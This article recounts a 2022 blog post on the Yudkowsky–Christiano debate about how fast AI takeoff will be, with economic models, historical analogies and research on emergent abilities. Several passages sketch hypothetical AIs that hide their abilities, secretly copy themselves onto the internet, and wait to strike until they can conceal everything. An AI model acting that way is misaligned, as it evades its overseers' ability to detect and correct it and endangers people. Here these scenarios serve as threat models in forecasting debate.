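# Scott Alexander's "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds"

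## The post, the debate behind it and the two predicted paths

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who expect such a period disagree about how long it will last and how much of it anyone will foresee. On 4 April 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarised and judged the best-known round of that dispute.

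Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has long warned that a superintelligent AI would by default kill everyone. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Both men expect AI to eventually bring explosively fast change and think it could end badly, but they disagree about what the years just before that change will look like.

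### From Hanson to the chat logs

The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson before thousands of blog readers, including Alexander. Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and no single date marks the change. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. In the extreme version, called FOOM, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within hours to months. Hanson also thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Alexander thought made Hanson's side of the argument less relevant.

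In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) remade the case for a gradual takeoff without relying on uploads. He argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. If both claims hold, lesser AIs will have drastically changed the world before the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

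Yudkowsky answered more than three years later, on 14 September 2021. At the request of the researcher Richard Ngo, he spent several hours going through the essay section by section in a chat room. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued until past midnight. In the transcript, they are blunt with each other and often unable to say what the other predicts (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). MIRI (2021), which published the logs almost unedited, lists further sessions between them later that September and a last one that ran from 19 October to 27 November.

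Alexander's post was the third in a series on these arguments, after one on Yudkowsky and Ngo and one on Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had used the computing power of brains to estimate when AI would arrive. Alexander told readers that he would treat a scattered exchange as if it had all happened at once. Several passages that appear as Christiano's answers to Yudkowsky come from the 2018 essay, which Christiano wrote three years before Yudkowsky made the objections they seem to answer.

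### What each man expects

Christiano gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition based on world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year (and, similarly, over eight years before it first doubles within two). Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling, or the end of the world as people know it, happens without such a four-year doubling first.

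The definition reflects a fairly concrete picture of what Christiano expects. Coding assistants start out poor and improve. Investment in AI climbs into the trillions of dollars, chip factories multiply, and the prices of their inputs soar. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive; the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano expects AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them. He therefore estimates that AI would take around a year to become "twice as impactful" at that point, whereas the fast view requires this to take only weeks.

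Christiano's essay described the rival view as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this description. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so no economist would ever record the 3,000%. In the same log he sketched one way this might happen. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, then sets the next version to work on itself. The result is better at building AI, so the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. This produces a more general system, which realizes it should hide its abilities and secretly copies itself elsewhere on the internet. He stressed that this was one route among many and that his view did not depend on its details. He was willing to use Christiano's test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first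 one-year doubling. On that reading, he thought it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come first.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky less than the title of Alexander's post suggests. He put the probability of fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%, and the probability of the wilder kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10–20%. Alexander, who reported the first figure as about a third, had not realised it was that high until he talked to Christiano. Christiano later raised the first figure to 40–50%, while his probability for the most abrupt scenarios fell below 10%. These changes are consistent because nearly all of his "fast" worlds now lie just over the test's boundary.

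### What each path means for preparation

The dispute matters mostly because the two paths require different work now. In Alexander's account of the slow path, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond. Governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get everything right in advance. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the usual messy political and economic competition, with many chances to influence events but no single place from which to control them.

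On the fast path, transformative AI arrives while the conventional wisdom is still that it's thirty years away. Alignment theory has to be finished by then, without any trial and error, and ready to load into the first system. But the one team that has that system controls what happens next, and if its members are sensible, they can act without lobbying anyone. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to build influence over government and corporate policy, and the less to perfect technical details beforehand.

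The two paths also differ in who does the alignment research. If AI is already a big business before it becomes dangerous, companies will run into small versions of the alignment problem in their own products and work on them for commercial reasons. People worried about catastrophe should then look for the parts that companies will miss. Without this period of commercial AI, they will have to do most of the work themselves.

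It is less clear how much the extra warning is worth. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* counts the chance to experiment on weaker AIs as an advantage of the slow path. But it also guesses, from very few examples, that people are more likely to halt a project with one obvious danger point, such as setting off the first nuclear bomb, than one whose danger grows gradually. Companies also tend to fix the faults their customers notice, and training that removes those faults can leave hidden ones in place. If that happens, years of commercial practice would teach less than one might hope.

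Yudkowsky himself objected to Christiano's prediction that on the slow path everyone would probably be "freaking out" before the most powerful systems arrived. He pointed to Covid-19, then in its second year. The world was alarmed, in a sense, yet regulators kept to their leisurely pace and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. He suspected that his colleagues expected the public to react as they themselves would.

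Yudkowsky has since put less weight on the question of speed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that the speed of takeoff makes no difference to the outcome, since a superintelligence that arrives slowly also kills everyone. Speed still affects when governments should act. If a sudden jump is possible at all, they cannot safely wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything, because little time may remain by then. This is a reason to start early whichever path one thinks more likely, and it is consistent with Christiano's position.

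### The test in numbers

An economy that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. In 2022, world output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in eight years requires 9% annual growth, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. Christiano's slow path therefore includes a stretch of at least four years in which world output grows by about 19% a year on average, far faster than it ever has.

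Christiano later applied the test to a simple model in which people and AIs are perfect substitutes, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, or 0.012. The total rose from 1.012 to 2 over those four years, a 1.98-fold increase that falls just short of a doubling, so under a strict reading of the test this is a fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the first one-year doubling comes later, when AI output goes from 2 to 5 and the total from 3 to 6. The total rose 2.85-fold in the four years before that, so takeoff is slow.

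| Years from the start of the first one-year doubling | Total output, AI tripling | Growth on the year before | Total output, AI growing 2.5-fold | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.01 | | 1.05 | |
| −3 | 1.04 | 2% | 1.13 | 7% |
| −2 | 1.11 | 7% | 1.32 | 17% |
| −1 | 1.33 | 20% | 1.80 | 36% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 3.00 | 67% |
| +1 | 4.00 | 100% | 6.00 | 100% |

In this model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about 2.97-fold a year, and small changes in the assumptions can change the result. If human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples, the four-year rise becomes about 2.2-fold and takeoff is slow. Christiano also expected people and AIs to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would make takeoff slower still. But he thought AI's output was at the time growing more than threefold a year. He concluded that takeoff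 might well be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how one values AI's contribution to AI research.

The left half of the table matters more to the disagreement with Yudkowsky than the verdict does. If AI output triples each year, the world fails Christiano's test, but it first goes through years of 7%, 20% and 50% growth, which nobody could overlook. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output has risen by just 12.5% in the previous four years. Yudkowsky's path is more extreme still, with no sign of AI in the growth figures beforehand. The test classifies all three paths as "fast", though a government would have plenty of warning on the first and none on the last.

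### Objections to the test

Yudkowsky's main objection to measuring AI progress by economic output was that regulation can keep useful AI out of the economy. He said in 2021 that a vaccine already took a day to design and years to get permission to sell, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change nothing. Building more houses was illegal in many places, and would still be illegal if robots built them. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. In his view, cleverness produces economic gains only when it is enough to get around the bureaucracy, as it was with Bitcoin, and an AI that clever would already be dangerous.

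Christiano answered with a list of things that AI could improve and that somebody would surely permit: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He expected some jurisdictions to refuse but thought it unlikely that the whole world would, since a country can more easily pass up growth when its neighbours manage 3% than when they manage 20%. Yudkowsky replied that the entire developed world rejects open borders without any coordination, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Neither persuaded the other much, and their disagreement was more about politics than about AI. Christiano did concede that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

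An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander illustrated this with an AI that wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and calculates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would do so. Its best plan is to hide its intelligence for a year. Outsiders would see disappointing growth and then a catastrophe. Yudkowsky added that the AI's incentive to act would change abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions would wait and do nothing suspicious, but it would strike once it was certain it could hide everything.

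Christiano's general answer, which covers some of this, is that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the final system, only more slowly. He expects a system able to "foom" in a month to come years before one able to do it in a day. Concealment seems to explain a quiet final year better than a quiet final decade, because it needs an AI that already understands its situation and has something to hide. The less capable systems before it would have had no reason to hold back. Even an AI pretending to be only as capable as a brilliant human would be worth a great deal to its owners. How capable the earlier systems would be is part of the argument over whether AI ability grows smoothly or jumps.

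Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, had a different objection to measuring takeoff by economic output. He argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output is an effect of AI's abilities and lags behind them, so people could lose control before growth speeds up. His precedent was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth sped up only around 1850. He also suggested that a government might build an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to change the economy. Output could then double slowly, over four years, after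 the contest was already lost. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by the conditions in the run-up: whether there are warning shots, how aware people are of the risk, how many rival powers and different kinds of AI there are, and how strange the world has become.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. He reasoned that AI products have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one widely in the months or years before something much better replaced it. That is a fair reply to the lag, but it assumes that buyers and regulators keep up, which is also at issue in the dispute over regulation. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. The obvious weakness in his historical case is that conquest by people with better ships is a loose analogy for losing control of a machine, and he warned against relying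 on it heavily.

A more technical criticism concerns Christiano's claim that he set his threshold roughly so that crossing it would break any plausible precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, checked this against estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the growth rate just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

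Christiano accepted the correction. He restated the threshold as something like the agricultural revolution but 10,000 times faster, and said he suspected that better data would make the two jumps look less abrupt. He has some grounds for that, since the figures for early history are largely guesses about population multiplied by a constant output per head, and AI Impacts called the records before 4000 BC sparse. Still, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense can no longer be called unprecedented in the economic record.

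### A misleading name

"Slow" is a poor word for a world economy growing at 19% a year, as Christiano said from the start. His 2018 essay pointed out that on the slow path AI starts to change the world earlier, and changes it more. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because it treats the date at which superintelligence comes within reach as fixed. On Yudkowsky's own graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later. The two men disagreed because they were making different comparisons. If superintelligence arrives in the same year on both paths, the slow path has more AI in every year before then. But superintelligence arrives later on the slow path if slow takeoff also means that it is harder to build.

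Alexander accepted the complaint in 2023. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* he wrote, as "penance" for his earlier usage, that progress can be both gradual and terrifying, like the slope of Everest to a skier, and that a "slow" takeoff must in one sense be the faster of the two. The post reviewed a model by Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who dropped the words "slow" and "fast" and instead estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Because the measure counts what AI is intelligent enough to do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, slow regulation does not distort it as it can distort output. It is also much harder to measure than output, which statistical offices publish every quarter, because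 the share of jobs an AI could do is a matter of judgement.

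## Whether AI ability grows smoothly or jumps

Regulation or concealment could keep AI out of the economic growth figures even if its abilities improved steadily. Yudkowsky also thinks the abilities will jump. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post illustrates how hard it can be to tell smooth progress from a jump. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but outsiders can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though the growth rate is the same in both years. Saying that progress is smooth therefore means little without naming the measure, and Yudkowsky and Christiano rarely agreed on which measure mattered.

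### Chimps and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the human brain. As Alexander tells it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-2. Perhaps AI will follow the same pattern, with most hundredfold increases bringing modest gains and one producing a system that can conquer the world.

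Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him, but replied that evolution selected chimps for living as chimps, which has little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture. An ability that nothing selects for can stay far below what a few simple changes would produce. Alexander calls this untapped ability an "overhang". He compares it to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A firm that cares about profit would not go years without a sales department, and AI firms care about usefulness from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise steadily, even if qualities that nobody is paying for rise in jumps.

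Yudkowsky accepted that deliberately pushing for generality would change the curve somewhat. He said GPT-3 was already general in a shallow way, since it covered a huge range of topics while being stupider than a chimp. But he still thought human evolution shows what kinds of design are possible. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and a few genes on top of a chimpanzee produced a mind that had evolved to chip handaxes and outwit its neighbours but could also build a nuclear plant. So at least one small design change greatly widens what a mind can do, and an AI project might stumble on it. Yudkowsky said Christiano's path asks for a specific miracle, in which someone builds an AI general enough to double the world economy over four years but nobody builds one general enough to end the world in that time.

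The evolutionary record is evidence that such a design exists, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers will find it before shallower systems have become enormously useful. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined one of the later sessions, noted that AI systems were already mastering a good deal of language and mathematics with far less computing power than a human brain, and that in many fields they had taken decades to pass through the range of human skill. He took both as evidence that AI was on a smoother path than evolution took to modern humans.

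Matthew Barnett, who commented on the published log, argued that humans became powerful more through culture than raw intelligence, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. He thought a species' power grows enormously once it can pass on knowledge faster than it loses it, but that this growth can begin only once. An AI slightly better than people at passing on knowledge would therefore join the existing economy rather than repeat the leap. Another commenter replied that the limits on human learning are mostly biological, while an AI need not sleep or age, can run many copies of itself, and has a whole industrial civilisation to study. I find this reply stronger for an AI well beyond human level than for the first AI to reach that level.

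Alexander tried to turn the example into a forecast. He measured evolution from the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, and AI research from the Dartmouth conference, which he dated to 1955. The seven million years between chimps and humans are 1.4% of the first span, and 1.4% of the 67 years from 1955 to 2022 is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably could not double world output, so a one-year gap would make takeoff fast by Christiano's economic test. Alexander called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Measuring evolution from the origin of life, about 3.8 billion years ago, reduces the gap to six and a half weeks.

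Alexander still felt that the step from chimp to human was a discontinuity, but Christiano convinced him not to give it much weight as evidence about AI. Alexander also complained that Yudkowsky kept bringing up chimps despite wanting to reason from how AI works rather than by analogy.

### Bombs, aeroplanes and chess engines

Alexander calls much of the remaining argument "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one, and each side keeps answering the other's analogies with its own. Alexander jokes that someone could also argue that AI will be slow because its hard metal case makes it like a turtle. Yudkowsky's cases include the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano's include chess engines, ships, computers and the Industrial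 Revolution, which barely shows up as a bend in Alexander's graph of British GDP.

These cases settle little, partly because the same event can look sudden or gradual depending on what one plots. The Wright Flyer was a sudden advance in powered flight, and Yudkowsky stressed that the prototypes before it did not fly 80% as well. But it did not immediately change the cost of travel, the kind of measure Christiano expects to improve smoothly because so many people are working on it. Yudkowsky thought even the atomic bomb could be made to look gradual by plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of per bomb. GDP adds up so many products that a jump in any one hardly moves it, which is why Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until AI bypasses the economy altogether.

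Go is a useful case because progress can be measured in Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's strongest system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate such gaps, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, up from a first guess of five or six. He conceded that this was a large jump and explained it by saying that hardly anyone had been trying before. Small teams and single programmers had set the earlier records, while DeepMind had far more staff and computing power.

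Cases like this led him to a general rule that jumps happen where few people have invested. Where many people are competing to improve something valuable, they have already taken the easy gains, so a newcomer rarely leaps far ahead. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, so he expected far fewer jumps like AlphaGo by then. But spending can itself jump, and Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

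Yudkowsky objected that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a busy field. The world was spending heavily on transport when the Wrights flew, and on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but very little of that money went into flying machines or Go. A trillion dollars could likewise go into AI while the decisive system comes from an odd prototype outside the main effort. This is a gap in the rule, since total investment is a poor measure of how thoroughly people have explored any particular idea. Christiano answered that AI methods are too similar for this to happen, because a technique that helps with general problem solving should also help with the things people are already paying for.

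Counting past jumps narrows the question only a little. AI Impacts found ten large, well-supported jumps across 38 technological trends, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them. One reader, Nuño Sempere, tried to correct for this and estimated a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for a starting figure as low as 5% for AI. He reasoned that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, does not rest on entirely new physics, that people have worked on it for sixty years, and that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. Some of the jumps AI Impacts found came from crossing a threshold. The first aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic nonstop was much faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing fell abruptly even though aeroplanes had been improving for years.

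Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were both trying hard to avoid trading competing examples back and forth, and that neither entirely managed it. Yudkowsky had already listed most of these examples in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and concluded that they contradicted each other too much to be a guide.

### AI that improves AI

That paper instead asked what happens when AI does the research that makes better AI. Yudkowsky illustrated this through a partly imagined argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Human engineers took about 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip. Minds running a million times faster would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. Other things would then slow them down, as Alexander notes, but nobody should expect the next doubling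 to take another 18 months. An economic trend measured while humans do all the thinking may not continue once AI does it.

Christiano agrees that the feedback will be explosive, but he thinks there will be warning, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will arrive before AI that is great at it. He expects research to speed up slightly, then significantly, then radically.

Yudkowsky replied that the difference between "mediocre" and "great" AI could be small, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in the factor thus changes the result nearly 500-million-fold.

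He also pointed out that "before" can mean five days as easily as five years. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. He equated this to a month of AI progress, or possibly an hour. On Alexander's scale, it would be about 12 hours.

The chain reaction shows that a smooth change in design can have a very abrupt effect, but the analogy leaves out how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That is under 12 minutes if a generation lasts a second, and almost two years if it lasts a day. Generations in a reactor are very short, but a new AI system may need weeks of experiments and training. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about whether AI can shorten that time.

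Christiano's scenario also ends in explosive growth. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the speed of AI research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. Research is twice as fast after 12 months, four times as fast after 18, eight times after 21 and sixteen times after 22 and a half. Mathematically, its speed becomes infinite at month 24, though physical limits would stop it first. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how much visible effect AI has before the explosion. In this example, research has already doubled in speed a year before the end, whereas Yudkowsky expects the world to notice little or nothing beforehand.

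The halving assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of research as the last. If each requires 1.8 times as much, because the easy discoveries have already been made, the doublings take 12, 10.8, 9.7 months and so on, which add up to ten years. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

Alexander said the neutron comparison confused him. Neutrons can die out, but an AI that has improved itself does not become less intelligent again, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical". He preferred to imagine Elon Musk working alone on an immortal, editable copy of his own brain. Musk would probably become superintelligent eventually, and the question is whether his second breakthrough would take more or less time than his first. I think this brings back a kind of threshold, because Musk's progress would slow down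 if discoveries got harder faster than he got cleverer, and speed up otherwise. But that gives no reason to expect AI to cross the threshold overnight.

Alexander was also unconvinced that there is a gap between AI that helps with research and AI that can do all of it. He doubted that an AI able to do two-thirds of groundbreaking research must be able to do the rest, since there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for some problems. He also doubted that AI would pass through the intermediate levels in days, because Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had probably made AI research a little easier without putting superintelligence a few days away. Yudkowsky therefore had to assume that AI would help a little, then that further progress would add nothing for a long time, and then that superintelligence would arrive. Alexander thought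 such a specific prediction needed specific evidence, and he didn't see any. He compared it to expecting a huge cliff just out of sight after a thousand miles of gentle slope, which wouldn't be the natural guess even if there had been a few cliffs earlier.

### What the GPT-3 trend left out

In the comments on the published log, Barnett posted a graph of language models' perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The GPT models roughly continued a trend that had begun years earlier. Barnett thought GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of that trend, which he did not find very impressive.

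Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the trend had continued only because somebody made it continue. Gwern argued that progress comes from a series of S-shaped curves, and that a new one has to appear before the old one flattens out. GPT-3 was important because it showed that simply making models bigger still worked, when many experts had expected it to stop. Alexander thought this was a good point but didn't quite address the question, since progress can depend on particular people's discoveries and still be gradual and predictable.

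Gwern's second, more basic objection was that no one can infer from a score of 0.80 bits per character (a close relative of perplexity) that a model will be useful, or from a score of 0.90 that it will be largely useless. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters. For this reason, Yudkowsky called gradualism a "shell game" in which gradualists point to a smooth line while the abilities people care about jump around, then promise that those abilities will be smooth too. Only someone who had already watched AI develop on a few other planets, and knew which score went with which ability, could use the line to predict abilities.

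Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast the number of jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its score on any existing benchmark, and said Yudkowsky should name better measures if he thought these were wrong. Alexander read the reply as partly an argument from incredulity that AI would have no important effect that rises gradually, but he didn't clearly say who was right. Christiano's offer answers the charge that gradualists will only predict perplexity, but it leaves Gwern's question open, because nobody can ask for a forecast of an ability nobody has thought of yet.

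### Are emergent abilities real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in AI models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models perform no better than chance at such tasks until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks.

Steady improvement on each part of a task can produce a test score that stays near zero for a long time and then surges. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each part right half the time, it scores 0.5^10, or 0.1%. At 80% per part it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. A pass mark can make the jump even sharper. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises smoothly with model size, but the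 test records only whether that score exceeds a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

This explains some of the reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that it doesn't explain them all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), for instance, models switch abruptly between kinds of behaviour during training, even when the measure is the probability they give the right answer minus the probability they give the wrong one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of what small models write, and notes that Schaeffer's group had allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

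A smooth overall trend can also hide jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits a model's total error into the errors on groups of similar examples. The total fell smoothly during most of training, while the errors on individual groups dropped suddenly at different times. This fits what both men say, because a measure that averages over many skills, as revenue does, can rise steadily while the skills themselves arrive abruptly. For Yudkowsky's fear to come true, one skill, or a few that arrive together, would have to matter enormously on their own.

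Chance seems to matter as well. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. Once models were big enough to learn the method at all, their probability of learning it rose fairly smoothly with size. But someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden leap or a steady climb, depending on luck. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

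They found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after retraining 80 copies of it, each with its final layers reset at random. When 5% of the training data was multiple-choice questions, most copies failed even to answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't, and above 20% all of them could. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could do it consistently at 10%. These experiments are far smaller than the training of a leading AI model, which developers can't afford to repeat dozens of times. If the same thing happens at that scale, a company could see an ability appear suddenly even though the odds of its appearing had been rising gradually for years.

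Gwern's claim that perplexity is useless now looks too strong. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, in which bits per character had a correlation of about −0.95 with test scores. Models that predict text better very reliably score higher, at least on existing tests. Predicting when a new ability will appear is harder. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who found that larger models improve predictably overall, but that nobody can tell in advance which abilities will emerge or when.

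Barez and colleagues have since made some progress on this. They give small models extra training on a task, measure how much earlier the ability appears, and use the pattern to predict whether it will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Researchers found most other early-warning signs by looking back through saved copies of a model when they already knew what it had learned. Even a forecast reaching four times the computing power would have covered only a small part of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which multiplied the number of parameters alone by about a hundred.

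## The search for a bet, the mathematics wager and the readers' verdicts

According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't expect to settle these questions by argument, and they agreed to look for testable predictions about the next five years and see whose view did better. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything, largely out of frustration. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano, and Christiano thought this was nonsense.

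Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding a bet. Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. Alexander points out that the two scenarios look the same until then. Yudkowsky also thinks the future is hard to predict, so he makes few confident forecasts that anyone could check. When a reader asked him for an event that he thought likely and Christiano didn't, he answered that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

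Some readers suspected Yudkowsky of avoiding bets. One complained that he was making his theory unfalsifiable instead of showing where it was weakest. A theory can predict little about the next five years and still be true, but then its author can't claim much credit for how those years turn out.

### A bet on growth

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a February 2022 post, Christiano said he and Yudkowsky had looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends.

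Christiano didn't expect many $10 million programmers either, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the danger from AI. But he was happy to bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of more than 10% real world growth before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible, and the growth would have to come from automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic.

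Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so this condition is much easier to meet than the doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. The bet is awkward for Yudkowsky. At fair odds for a 25% chance, he would have to risk $3 to win $1. Christiano could collect as soon as the fourth year of fast growth ended, but Yudkowsky would have to wait until 2045, or until the end was so close that four such years could no longer happen. Christiano's example of the latter was a year of 50% growth following a year of less than 10%, after which Yudkowsky might not have long to spend the money.

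Christiano called this arrangement "kind of unsatisfying". A later deadline would have raised his probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. The bet is also a flawed test of takeoff, because Yudkowsky would win if powerful AI hadn't been built by 2045.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

They finally made a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and can score up to 42 points. In November 2021 a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

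Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 Olympiad, first said 4%. He then went through ten recent Olympiad papers and imagined how a very impressive automatic theorem prover would do. He thought it would probably fail to win gold in four of those years, might just manage it in another four, and had a realistic chance in two. The papers were easier than he remembered, and in some years solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. He doubled his estimate to 8% and kept the 4% for the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem.

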